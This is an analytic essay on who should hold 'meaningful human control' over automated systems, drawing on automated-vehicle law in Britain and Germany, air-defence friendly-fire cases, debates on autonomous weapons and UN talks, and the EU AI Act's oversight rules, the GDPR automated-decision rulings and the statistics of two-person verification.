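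Some vehicles, such as driverless taxis, will have no user-in-charge. They need a licensed operator, which in this Act means a company rather than the person supervising the vehicle. The operator must detect problems during a journey and respond to them.

Under these rules, engineers can't rely on the human to step in at the last second. A transition demand has to reach anyone who could lawfully be in the driver's seat, including a deaf person, and leave them enough time to prepare. The vehicle has to keep driving safely in the meantime and cope safely if they never respond. The Act doesn't set a number of seconds, so regulations will have to. Because take-over times vary, any figure short enough to be practical will be too short for some people. That is tolerable only because the vehicle must be able to stay safe when nobody takes over.

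Most of this is not yet in operation. The Act became law in May 2024 but depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

### Germany: a person at the other end of the line

Germany legislated earlier. A 2021 act amending the Road Traffic Act allows vehicles with no driver in approved operating areas, but each must have a technical supervisor. The supervisor must be a natural person, so a company can't fill the role itself. A 2022 ordinance added requirements for the supervisor's qualifications, including a technical education. Both the act and the ordinance are in force.

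The supervisor doesn't drive the vehicle or watch it continuously. Suppose a lorry is blocking a lane, and the only way past is to cross a solid white line. The software may not break traffic law by itself, so the vehicle stops, proposes a manoeuvre and sends her the data she needs to judge it. She can approve the manoeuvre or leave the vehicle where it is. If she approves a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stay in what the law calls a minimal-risk state, standing still in the safest available place with its hazard lights on. She also has to switch off the driving function when the vehicle signals the need, respond to reports of faults, and contact the passengers if the vehicle enters a minimal-risk state.

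The law gives the supervisor no immunity like that of the British user-in-charge, but she needs it less because she isn't legally the driver. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for damage even when not at fault, and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor. She can still be liable for her own negligence.

Under German law since 2017, by contrast, a person in the driving seat who switches on a highly automated system is still legally the driver. She may turn her attention away from the road, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car prompts her or when it is obvious that she should. The second duty is awkward because a driver who is allowed to look away can easily miss obvious signs that she needs to take over.

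For vehicles without a driver, this arrangement mostly avoids the problem of take-over time. A stationary vehicle can wait 30 seconds for an answer if it has stopped somewhere safe. Engineers have to build a reliable radio link and displays that let a remote person judge a situation she has only just seen. If the link fails, the vehicle must go into the minimal-risk state.

Her approval is the weak point. A supervisor who answers many vehicles' requests, nearly all of which are sensible, could easily develop automation bias and end up like the soldier with the fire button. The law requires that she have the data to decide, but can't ensure that she uses it.

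The two countries also differ on who should have control. German law fits the right-person reading fairly well for exceptional manoeuvres, because a qualified person in a defined role must approve them. Neither country requires an individual to control ordinary driving, the kind in which Herzberg was killed. If an authorised vehicle in Britain hit a pedestrian, the law would hold a company responsible, and whether anyone in the company met the tracing condition would depend on how it had organised its work.

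### What the log has to show

When blame depends on who was driving, someone has to be able to prove who that was. German law requires records of when control passes between the human and the system, when the system asks the human to take over, and when the system has a technical fault. For vehicles without a driver, the keeper must also store data, including the quality of the radio connection, on accidents, near misses and the supervisor's interventions. Britain's Act lets regulators demand such data, and makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from them or give them false safety information.

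A fair record needs separate times for the car's request that the human take over, the human's first action and the switch in control, and it has to start well before the crash. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the software off. A log that showed only who was in control at the moment of the collision would have listed her as the driver. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers had started to act before the assistance disengaged.

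## Weapons: the commander, the operator and the chain of command

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing all three people on board. A Patriot crew sits in a control station and watches symbols that software assigns to whatever the radar detects. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, much longer than a driver has when a car's software fails, but still made the wrong decision.

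*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reconstructs both cases from the official inquiries and from the work of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who spent much of his career on the Patriot. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters like the Patriot's. The battery sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer, and got no reply. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile, so the crew launched. The officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

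The Patriot fired on 11 targets in that campaign, two of which were friendly aircraft. On 25 March a third battery locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and destroyed it.

A crew can run the Patriot in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the operators make each decision to fire. In automatic mode, they put the system into a ready state, and it then fires by itself unless they stop it, which they may have only seconds to do. The army favoured automatic mode because it expected ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for anyone to consider each one. But the British account of the Tornado incident describes a crew that launched the missile, so these operators seem to have decided to fire rather than just failed to veto. Their decision did not protect the Tornado, because everything they knew about it came from the software.

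### What the inquiries concluded

The British board of inquiry found several causes, including the criteria for classifying missiles, the firing doctrine, the crew's training, the procedures for identifying friendly aircraft and the Tornado's own identification equipment. The classification criteria were very broad because they were based on the anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

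The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Army Research Laboratory concluded that the army had automated the Patriot without due regard for the effect on its operators, and had shown "blind faith in technology". Between the two wars with Iraq, the army became so confident in automatic mode that it trained crews less and staffed them with less experienced people. It also knew that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but it treated this as a fault that engineers would soon correct and didn't warn the operators.

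The lieutenant knew he was responsible, but he didn't know when the software was likely to be wrong. Some engineers and testers did know, but they weren't in the control station and probably didn't expect to answer for a particular launch. So the tracing condition seems to fail here, as it does in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of the programmers and the poorly trained commanders.

After the shootdowns, the military required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the air force's controlling authority before firing. This was a sensible choice of who should hold control, because the air force knows where its own planes are. But Hawley writes that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", since a ballistic missile leaves too little time to ask for authorisation.

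A driverless lorry that can't reach its German supervisor can stop and keep its hazard lights on. Air defence often has no such safe state, because if a battery holds its fire and the track is a real missile, the people it protects may die.

Iran's air defence failed in a different way in January 2020, when a Tor-M1 battery fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board. According to the Iranian commander, the operator mistook the plane for a cruise missile and tried to ask his superiors for permission to fire, but jamming or heavy radio traffic blocked the message. He had about ten seconds to decide, and he fired. He seems to have known that his superiors should make the decision, but the system let him fire without their permission, and he had orders to expect cruise missiles.

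### A small role that is very hard to perform

Bode and Watts catalogue 28 air-defence systems and study four that brought down aircraft by mistake. They argue that as designers automated more of the work, operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it, in roles that are minimal but "impossibly complex". The operator only has to let the system fire or stop it, but to have a good reason to stop it, she must know how the software classifies tracks, what else is in the sky, and how this kind of software tends to go wrong. The Patriot's software alone has more than 3.5 million lines of code. Most of the time she has almost nothing to do, which dulls her attention, and then she has far too much to do in a few seconds.

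Telling operators to be more sceptical wouldn't solve this. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes disregarded correct information on their instruments and shot down an Iranian airliner. An operator has to know when to trust the machine, and general trust or distrust doesn't help her with that.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for control over a particular attack. The operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. She must understand the situation around her, which may require information from sources other than the system. She must be able to examine the machine's choice critically, which takes time. She must also be able to abort the attack.

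They think armies have already settled for much less, without announcing it. At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before missile defences use lethal fire, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley says that little more than a person's presence at the control station can satisfy it.

Their evidence is limited because they chose four disasters. A study of disasters can't show how often crews stop a wrong launch, and those cases rarely make the news. But their explanation doesn't depend on that rate, because an operator who sees the sky only through the software can't correct the software, however often it is right.

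### Commanders, operators and individual attacks

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Under the 2023 version, "commanders and operators" should be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". To that end, the weapon must be easy for trained operators to understand, give clear feedback about its status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

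The directive therefore covers both commanders and operators, but it doesn't specify how they divide the work. "Judgment" is also easier to satisfy than "control", since a commander can exercise judgment a day before the attack. The design requirements mostly help the operator, and they would have helped the Patriot crew only if "understandable" included knowing which kinds of track the software got wrong. The directive does specify that high-ranking officials must approve certain weapons and may make exceptions to the policy, but these officials approve types of weapon rather than particular targets.

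Article 36 instead specified what humans must control and left open which human does it. Its 2016 paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*, argued that the law of war applies to attacks and that humans have to make the legal judgements about them. A weapon therefore can't be allowed to move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, though it may strike several objects within a single attack. States also can't stretch the word "attack" to cover a whole campaign, because one decision at the start would then cover everything that followed.

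Article 36 demands that some human have enough control over each attack. In the notation for the three readings, this makes o, the outcome that someone must control, fairly small, since it is a single attack. The demand is met if a captain judges the first attack and a sergeant judges the second.

### Three jobs for the human

Amoroso and Tamburrini's three grounds for human control, which are the law of war, responsibility and dignity, each give the human a job.

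The human's first job is to be a fail-safe. Image classifiers under deliberate attack have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which no soldier would do. A weapon could make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average and still make some that any soldier would catch. The law requires armies to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, and it is hard to see how an army could do that while leaving out the person who would catch such mistakes.

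The second job is to bear accountability. International criminal courts generally convict people who acted with intent or knowledge. Suppose a loitering weapon such as Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours in search of radars, destroys a radar that the enemy has moved next to a hospital. The commander can plead that she didn't know and couldn't have known. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a test of control from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would happen if she gave it and wouldn't if she didn't. In a cluttered battlefield she often can't know which situations are similar, so she can't be confident that she has this control. Making her state compensate for the loss doesn't solve the problem, because compensation doesn't condemn a crime.

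The third job is to make the moral decision, so that a decision to kill someone comes from a being that can understand what it is deciding. This is Sparrow's dignity argument.

They insist that people must do all three jobs in every case, but not that one person must do them all. Operators are the natural fail-safe, and commanders are the natural people to put on trial. The Patriot case shows a drawback of splitting the jobs that way. The lieutenant was the fail-safe, but the people who had cut the lieutenant's training could hardly have been tried for shooting down the Tornado.

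How much control the jobs require depends on the weapon, and Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single standard. The Dutch government has treated control at the planning stage as enough, which they find too loose for a weapon that looks for targets nobody knew about in advance. A ban on all autonomy would be too strict, because it would outlaw defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. They distinguish five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

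| Level | What the human does | Where they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | Everywhere |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that software has selected | Targets that people chose during planning; human targets only in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas |
| 4 | Watches, and can stop an attack | Purely defensive weapons aimed at objects |
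| 5 | Sets the mission and takes no further part | Almost nowhere, unless the area and time are tiny |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States would have to agree on each exception, in rules that specify what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. A weapon that learns, loiters or flies in a swarm would need more human control because its behavior is harder to predict.

The Royal Air Force once made a similar adjustment on its own initiative. Its Brimstone missile could search an area and choose its own target, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. So in 2007 the air force urgently requested a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

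The scheme seems right to set different rules for a rocket interceptor and a loitering bomb, but it is hard to apply to the Patriot. Against incoming missiles, the Patriot is a defensive weapon aimed at objects, so level 4 would be enough. Against aircraft with people in them, the crew should have much more control. But the software classifies the target, and it misclassified the Tornado as a missile, so the weaker rule would have applied. Amoroso and Tamburrini could answer that the rules also depend on the place, and that level 4 shouldn't apply in a sky full of allied aircraft. That would probably have saved the Tornado, but it would also make the battery slower against real missiles.

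### Limits set in advance

A gunner doesn't guide an artillery shell after firing it, but few people would say she has therefore lost control of her weapon. Wood (2026) argues that people also keep control of a weapon that selects targets with nobody watching, provided they have limited it well enough beforehand.

Each limit rules out a group of possible outcomes. Some limits come from the hardware. A weapon that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. A weapon can also switch itself off after an hour. The commander then adds limits by choosing the place and time and, finally, the target profile.

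Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It reliably distinguishes tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or tractors. A careful commander will keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it on farmland only at night, when enemy tanks are still out and the farmers are at home. Once she has set enough limits like these, nearly everything the weapon could still do is something she meant it to do. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people write the rules a weapon follows, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, people need to be in the policy loop.

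Wood also thinks that the demand for control over individual attacks is a disguised ban. He says it would prohibit missile defences that armies have used for decades, and might rule out ordinary weapons that release several warheads, if each warhead counts as an attack. The objection about warheads doesn't really apply to Article 36, whose 2016 paper lets one attack include several strikes, and Wood himself notes that an attack in law can be a larger, concerted effort. The objection about missile defences is stronger, and Amoroso and Tamburrini accept it when they make an exception for defensive weapons.

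Wood has a more philosophical objection to the tracking condition. He imagines a smart thermostat that learns how warm he feels. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat makes the room colder, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The thermostat has failed to respond to a moral reason, but it is still under his control, and he is at fault for forgetting. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and uses that control criminally. This view keeps the blame on the person at fault. But "control" then means very little by itself, and an army needs a further standard for using it well.

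Wood assumes that deployers act in good faith, that their weapons don't learn in the field, and that deployers know what errors their weapons make. That is a lot to assume in a war. The Patriot crew didn't know what errors their system made. Several people had also set the limits on the Patriot without knowing about each other's choices. Someone had chosen broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which would have done no harm if no allied aircraft had been flying there. Someone else had put a battery under the route of British jets. A person who knew both facts could have narrowed the criteria or moved the battery.

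Wood writes that the debate about meaningful human control concerns the relation between humans and machines, not which humans are involved. But his own argument seems to depend on which humans are involved, because limits set in advance amount to control only if one person, or a staff in close communication, knows all of them.

The two sides nearly agree when the time is short enough and the area small enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow level 5 where the limits make the choice of target traceable to a person, and Wood accepts that precautions have to grow as the strike gets further from the launch. They still disagree about dignity. Wood says that a weapon doesn't decide who dies, because it only executes a process that people chose. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), objects to the process itself. She told NPR, in *Killer robots*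 (2026), that better technology can't fix a life-and-death decision determined by an algorithm, and called it a moral red line. If she is right, no limits would make these weapons acceptable, at least when they target people.

### Groups, law and command

Miller, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, allows that responsibility may be collective, whereas the accounts so far look for one person with enough control. In a mortar crew, one soldier spots the target, another aims and a third drops the round. None of them could have hit the target alone, but they acted together to the same end, so it is natural to hold them jointly responsible. In the earlier notation, no single person reaches t, but the group does. Armies do almost everything this way. If a demand for control requires one fully informed person behind each death, perhaps no army has ever met it, with or without machines.

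This is a serious reason not to read too much into the absence of a single controller. But the mortar crew can talk to each other, while the Patriot's engineers, trainers and operators shared the aim of protecting troops from missiles without sharing the information that would have let any of them correct the others. Calling them jointly responsible is probably fair, but it wouldn't have given the lieutenant any more control. Criminal courts also try people one at a time. Miller himself would still prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop.

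Other critics think the new standard is unnecessary because the law of war already contains whatever is useful in it. Armies may not attack civilians or cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These critics argue that a weapon nobody could use within these rules is already illegal, and that requiring human control over other weapons would forbid lawful attacks and might lead to more deaths. Switzerland proposed on this basis that each state strictly review its own weapons for compliance with the law, and military powers liked the proposal.

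Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that national reviews will differ from state to state and from year to year, and that American officials can override their own policy. The wording of the protocol suggests another reply. It places the duty to take precautions on those who plan or decide on an attack, but it doesn't specify who must stop one. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if the target turns out not to be military, and if nobody is watching the weapon, there may be no one who can do that. Wood would say that the planners should have made such a surprise unlikely. That may be enough for a ten-minute attack on a stretch of desert.

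Some writers would replace "control" with "command". Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command*, from 2023, borrows the idea of an advance care directive, in which patients decide how doctors should treat them if they can no longer choose. A commander could likewise set out in advance what an autonomous weapon may do in situations that move too fast or too slowly for anyone to supervise. The argument for "command" is that commanders have never controlled each shot. They state an aim, set limits, and answer for what their subordinates do, and this is not considered a loss of human control.

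"Command" is clearer than "control" about who should hold it, because command belongs to an officer with a defined authority. But command is a less demanding standard. A commander can leave many decisions open because her soldiers understand her aim and can refuse an unlawful order. If a column of trucks turns out to be carrying refugees, a sergeant can hold fire without any rule about refugees, whereas an advance directive covers that case only if its writers foresaw it.

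### What governments have agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this to stop negotiations on a binding treaty, which more than 120 countries support. Campaigners turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold its own meeting on the subject, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against.

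The working draft in Geneva now refers to "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the earlier phrase too political. Under the 2025 draft, a weapon's effects should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to "those responsible for their use", and people should operate it under "a responsible chain of command".

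In November 2026 the convention's members met to decide what to do with this work. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed to start negotiating rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

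On 21 November, delegates to UN talks on "killer robots" agreed to spend two years drawing up rules, but left open whether the rules would be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations wouldn't accept "negotiate". The agreement goes further than the talks had before, but it doesn't specify how much control to require or who should hold it.

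The United States and China reached their own understanding in the same week. After Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi had called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese account doesn't mention weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

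Taken literally, Bessent's sentence requires only that one human be involved in launching a major operation, which could include thousands of attacks over several weeks. The soldier with the fire button would meet that requirement, and so would an operation in which people approved the first day's plan and machines chose every target afterwards. Article 36 wrote "individual attacks" to exclude that kind of operation.

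An earlier agreement was narrower and stronger. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that in November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of a White House statement that the Chinese summary echoed. The agreement concerns one specific decision, so a human somewhere in the operation wouldn't be enough, but it leaves each country to determine which human has that control.

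None of these texts assigns control over an attack to a particular person. Most refer to a group, such as commanders and operators or a chain of command, and the protocol's "those who plan or decide" covers anyone who takes the decision. The 1987 American law comes closest to the right-person reading because it requires a decision at an appropriate level of authority, which implies that some levels are inappropriate. Hinds was more definite than any of the drafts when she told NPR that the commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force.

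A treaty could adopt her view and name the commander, but it would then have to specify what a battery should do when the operator can't reach the commander. A rule to hold fire would have saved the airliner over Iran, but it would also leave a city undefended whenever an enemy jams the radio. For missile defence, states will probably want to let the operator fire. The operator is then the right person to hold control for those ten seconds, and the treaty would have to require the training, the independent information about friendly and civilian aircraft, and the knowledge of the software's faults that the Patriot crew lacked.

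## European law: named overseers and the two-person check

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more specific than the weapons texts about who must oversee a machine. Anyone who uses a "high-risk" AI system at work must assign particular people to oversee it, and for one kind of system, two of them must approve a result. High-risk systems include AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and AI for listed sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit, policing, border control and the courts.

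### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act applies to the provider, which is usually the company that designed the system and sells it. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
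- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to score job applicants, and Marta, a recruiter, oversees it. She might need to know that the designers tested it on very few people over 55. She might also need to know whether a score of 40 means a 40% chance of something or just a low rank. She has to be able to interview someone the software ranked last, and to switch the software off without losing the applications.

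Nothing on this list requires Marta to look at every applicant. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system, not to be present, so she can be on the loop. The Act also sets no figure for how much control is enough. It lists abilities that overseers must have "as appropriate and proportionate", and requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

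Awareness of automation bias differs from the other abilities on the list. Marta could demonstrate those in a test, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI assistance, and concludes that Article 14 anticipates this failure but can't prevent it.

### Who gets the job

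The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, here the supermarket chain, to assign oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Anyone who lacks one of these four things is the wrong person to assign. The Patriot lieutenant had the authority to fire but too little training. Vasquez, in Uber's test car, had training and a working brake but very little support.

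This is close to the right-person reading, except that the Act only specifies the qualities the person must have and lets the deployer choose her. The chain can pick Marta or any equally capable colleague, and can rotate the job among them. The applicants have no say. The chain must tell them that it uses the software, but it doesn't have to say who oversees it.

The Act also covers only half of the tracing condition. Marta must understand the system, but neither article requires her to know that others may hold her responsible for what it does. The Act places the duties on the companies. Her employer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, monitor how it works, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

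The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened a neighbouring rule, Article 4, which had required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Companies now need only take measures to support that knowledge, and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The change matters less for high-risk systems, because Article 26 still requires competent overseers, and the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that its wording on this has not changed.

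### When the rules start

None of this binds Marta's employer yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. The European Union gave as its reason that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are:

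| Systems | Oversight rules apply from |
|---|---|
| AI for the listed uses, such as hiring, credit and remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change to their design |

"Older" means already on the market or in service when the rules start. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside Article 14 for years, as long as its designers don't change it much. That gives them a reason to sell early and, worse, a reason not to improve the tool afterwards.

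### When a human has really decided

Courts can already apply another rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", companies could try to avoid the rule by putting an employee at the end of the process. Two rulings in 2023 made that harder.

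The first came from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A woman the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it said were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. By that argument, Article 22 didn't apply to SCHUFA, because it only calculated a number.

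In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges also worried that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The credit agency, SCHUFA, would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

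The ruling therefore places the decision with the organisation that has the information, though a different one signs the refusal. It also depends on how the bank's loan officer uses the score rather than on her mere presence. If her answer almost always follows from the score, her share under Douer and Meyer's formula would also be close to zero. But as with the chemist's rare veto, we can't tell from that figure whether she is careful or never reads the file. The court didn't say how much reliance on the score is too much. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the outcome rested on a factual finding about how banks use the scores, so a lender that used them differently might get a different result.

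The other ruling concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its software only did the first check for fraud, against dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision under protocols that required them to analyse other facts.

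In April 2023 the court held that three of the four decisions were solely automated. Uber hadn't explained what influence the employees had, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes this passage and adds that the lower court had decided the point in Uber's favour. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

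The interview is better evidence that a human took part than that she was in control, since an employee can listen and then do what the software recommends. Two careful reviewers might also reach a sound decision without phoning anyone, but a court can judge only what the company can show. European data protection authorities apply a similar test, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023). Human involvement can't be symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. To show that it meets this test, a company would want its software to record what else the reviewer looked at, whether she heard from the person concerned, and how often she disagreed with the software.

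The drivers did not get their information straight away after winning. WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a district court found that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal ruling on two drivers, and that its penalties had reached €584,000. A foundation has since brought a collective claim arguing that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides with no human involved (Rechtspraak, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*).

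In its appeal ruling, the Amsterdam court read the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic as covering only decisions that are solely automated. So if Uber made its human review genuine, a driver would lose the right to learn how the software had contributed. Metikoš prefers the reading of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted such a request even though the decision wasn't solely automated.

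### Two checkers

Uber had two people on each case, and the court still found almost no human involvement. The AI Act also requires two people for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so each of them can block the match.

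The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border guards have the most obvious uses for this technology, so in some countries the rule could cover few of the cases people worry about.

The police still face other limits under Article 26. To search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, no later than 48 hours after the search. They don't need it to make a first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They also may not make a decision with harmful legal effects for someone solely on the basis of the match, so the question of what "solely" means comes up here too.

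A second checker can catch false matches that the first one misses. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, where the faces belong to different people. If the two make their errors independently, the chance that both confirm the same false match is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%, so adding the second checker cuts these errors by 90%.

Two checkers' errors are independent if a mistake by the first doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the second. Their errors are unlikely to be independent when they compare faces. Software that searches a large database picks out the people who look most like the one on camera, so some false matches will be near-doubles who would fool almost anybody. Suppose one false match in ten is a near-double, and each checker misses 55% of these but only 5% of the rest. Each checker still misses 10% of false matches overall (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05),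 but both miss about 3.3% (0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05²), even if they never speak to each other.

In general, let m be the chance that a checker misses a particular false match, and let it vary from match to match in the same way for both checkers. If nothing else links their errors, both miss a share equal to

average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m.

The first term is the 1%. The second is the extra error from anything that makes a match hard for both checkers to judge. A shared screen adds to it, because a blurred or badly cropped photograph misleads both of them. Shared trust in the machine adds to it too. If the screen shows "97% match", both will look less carefully at the false matches that the software scored highly.

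The joint miss rate rises if the second checker can see the first one's answer. For example, if she adopts it half the time and judges for herself the other half, the rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%.

| Arrangement | False matches that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One checker | 100 |
| Two, with independent errors | 10 |
| Two, with some near-doubles | 33 |
| Two, where the second copies the first half the time | 55 |
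| Two, where the second always copies the first | 100 |

In every row, each checker alone misses 10%, so training records and individual error rates wouldn't reveal the difference. The deployer has to test the pair, for example by slipping 100 known false matches into their work. If each checker misses 10 and their errors are independent, they should have about one miss in common. Six in common would be strong evidence that they share a source of error.

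The word "separately" in Article 14(5) seems to rule out the last two rows, but it doesn't clearly require the checkers to have different information. According to a recital to the Act (an explanatory passage before the articles), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, both checkers may come from the same organisation and one may be the person operating the system. An officer who chose the photograph and started the search probably hopes for a result, so she is a less independent checker than someone who did neither. A designer acting on the arithmetic would hide the match score and the first checker's answer until both had decided, and would give the second checker different photographs where there are any.

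Adding a second checker also means that more true matches are rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, independently of the other, the pair rejects 9.75%, because one refusal is enough. That is probably acceptable when a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, but less clearly so when the search is for a missing child.

### Green's objection

A rule that produces checkers like Uber's may be worse than having no rule. Ben Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. He finds that people are mostly unable to do the overseeing these policies expect, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. A public body can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm because a human will supposedly catch its mistakes, and when it harms someone, the body and its supplier can blame that human.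 The rules would then create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green wants public bodies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review before they adopt it.

A defender of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't depend on Marta alone. High-risk systems must also meet other requirements, such as those on the quality of their training data, and under Article 14 oversight is aimed particularly at the risks that persist despite them. An overseer who catches a third of the errors is also better than none if the supermarket would use the software anyway.

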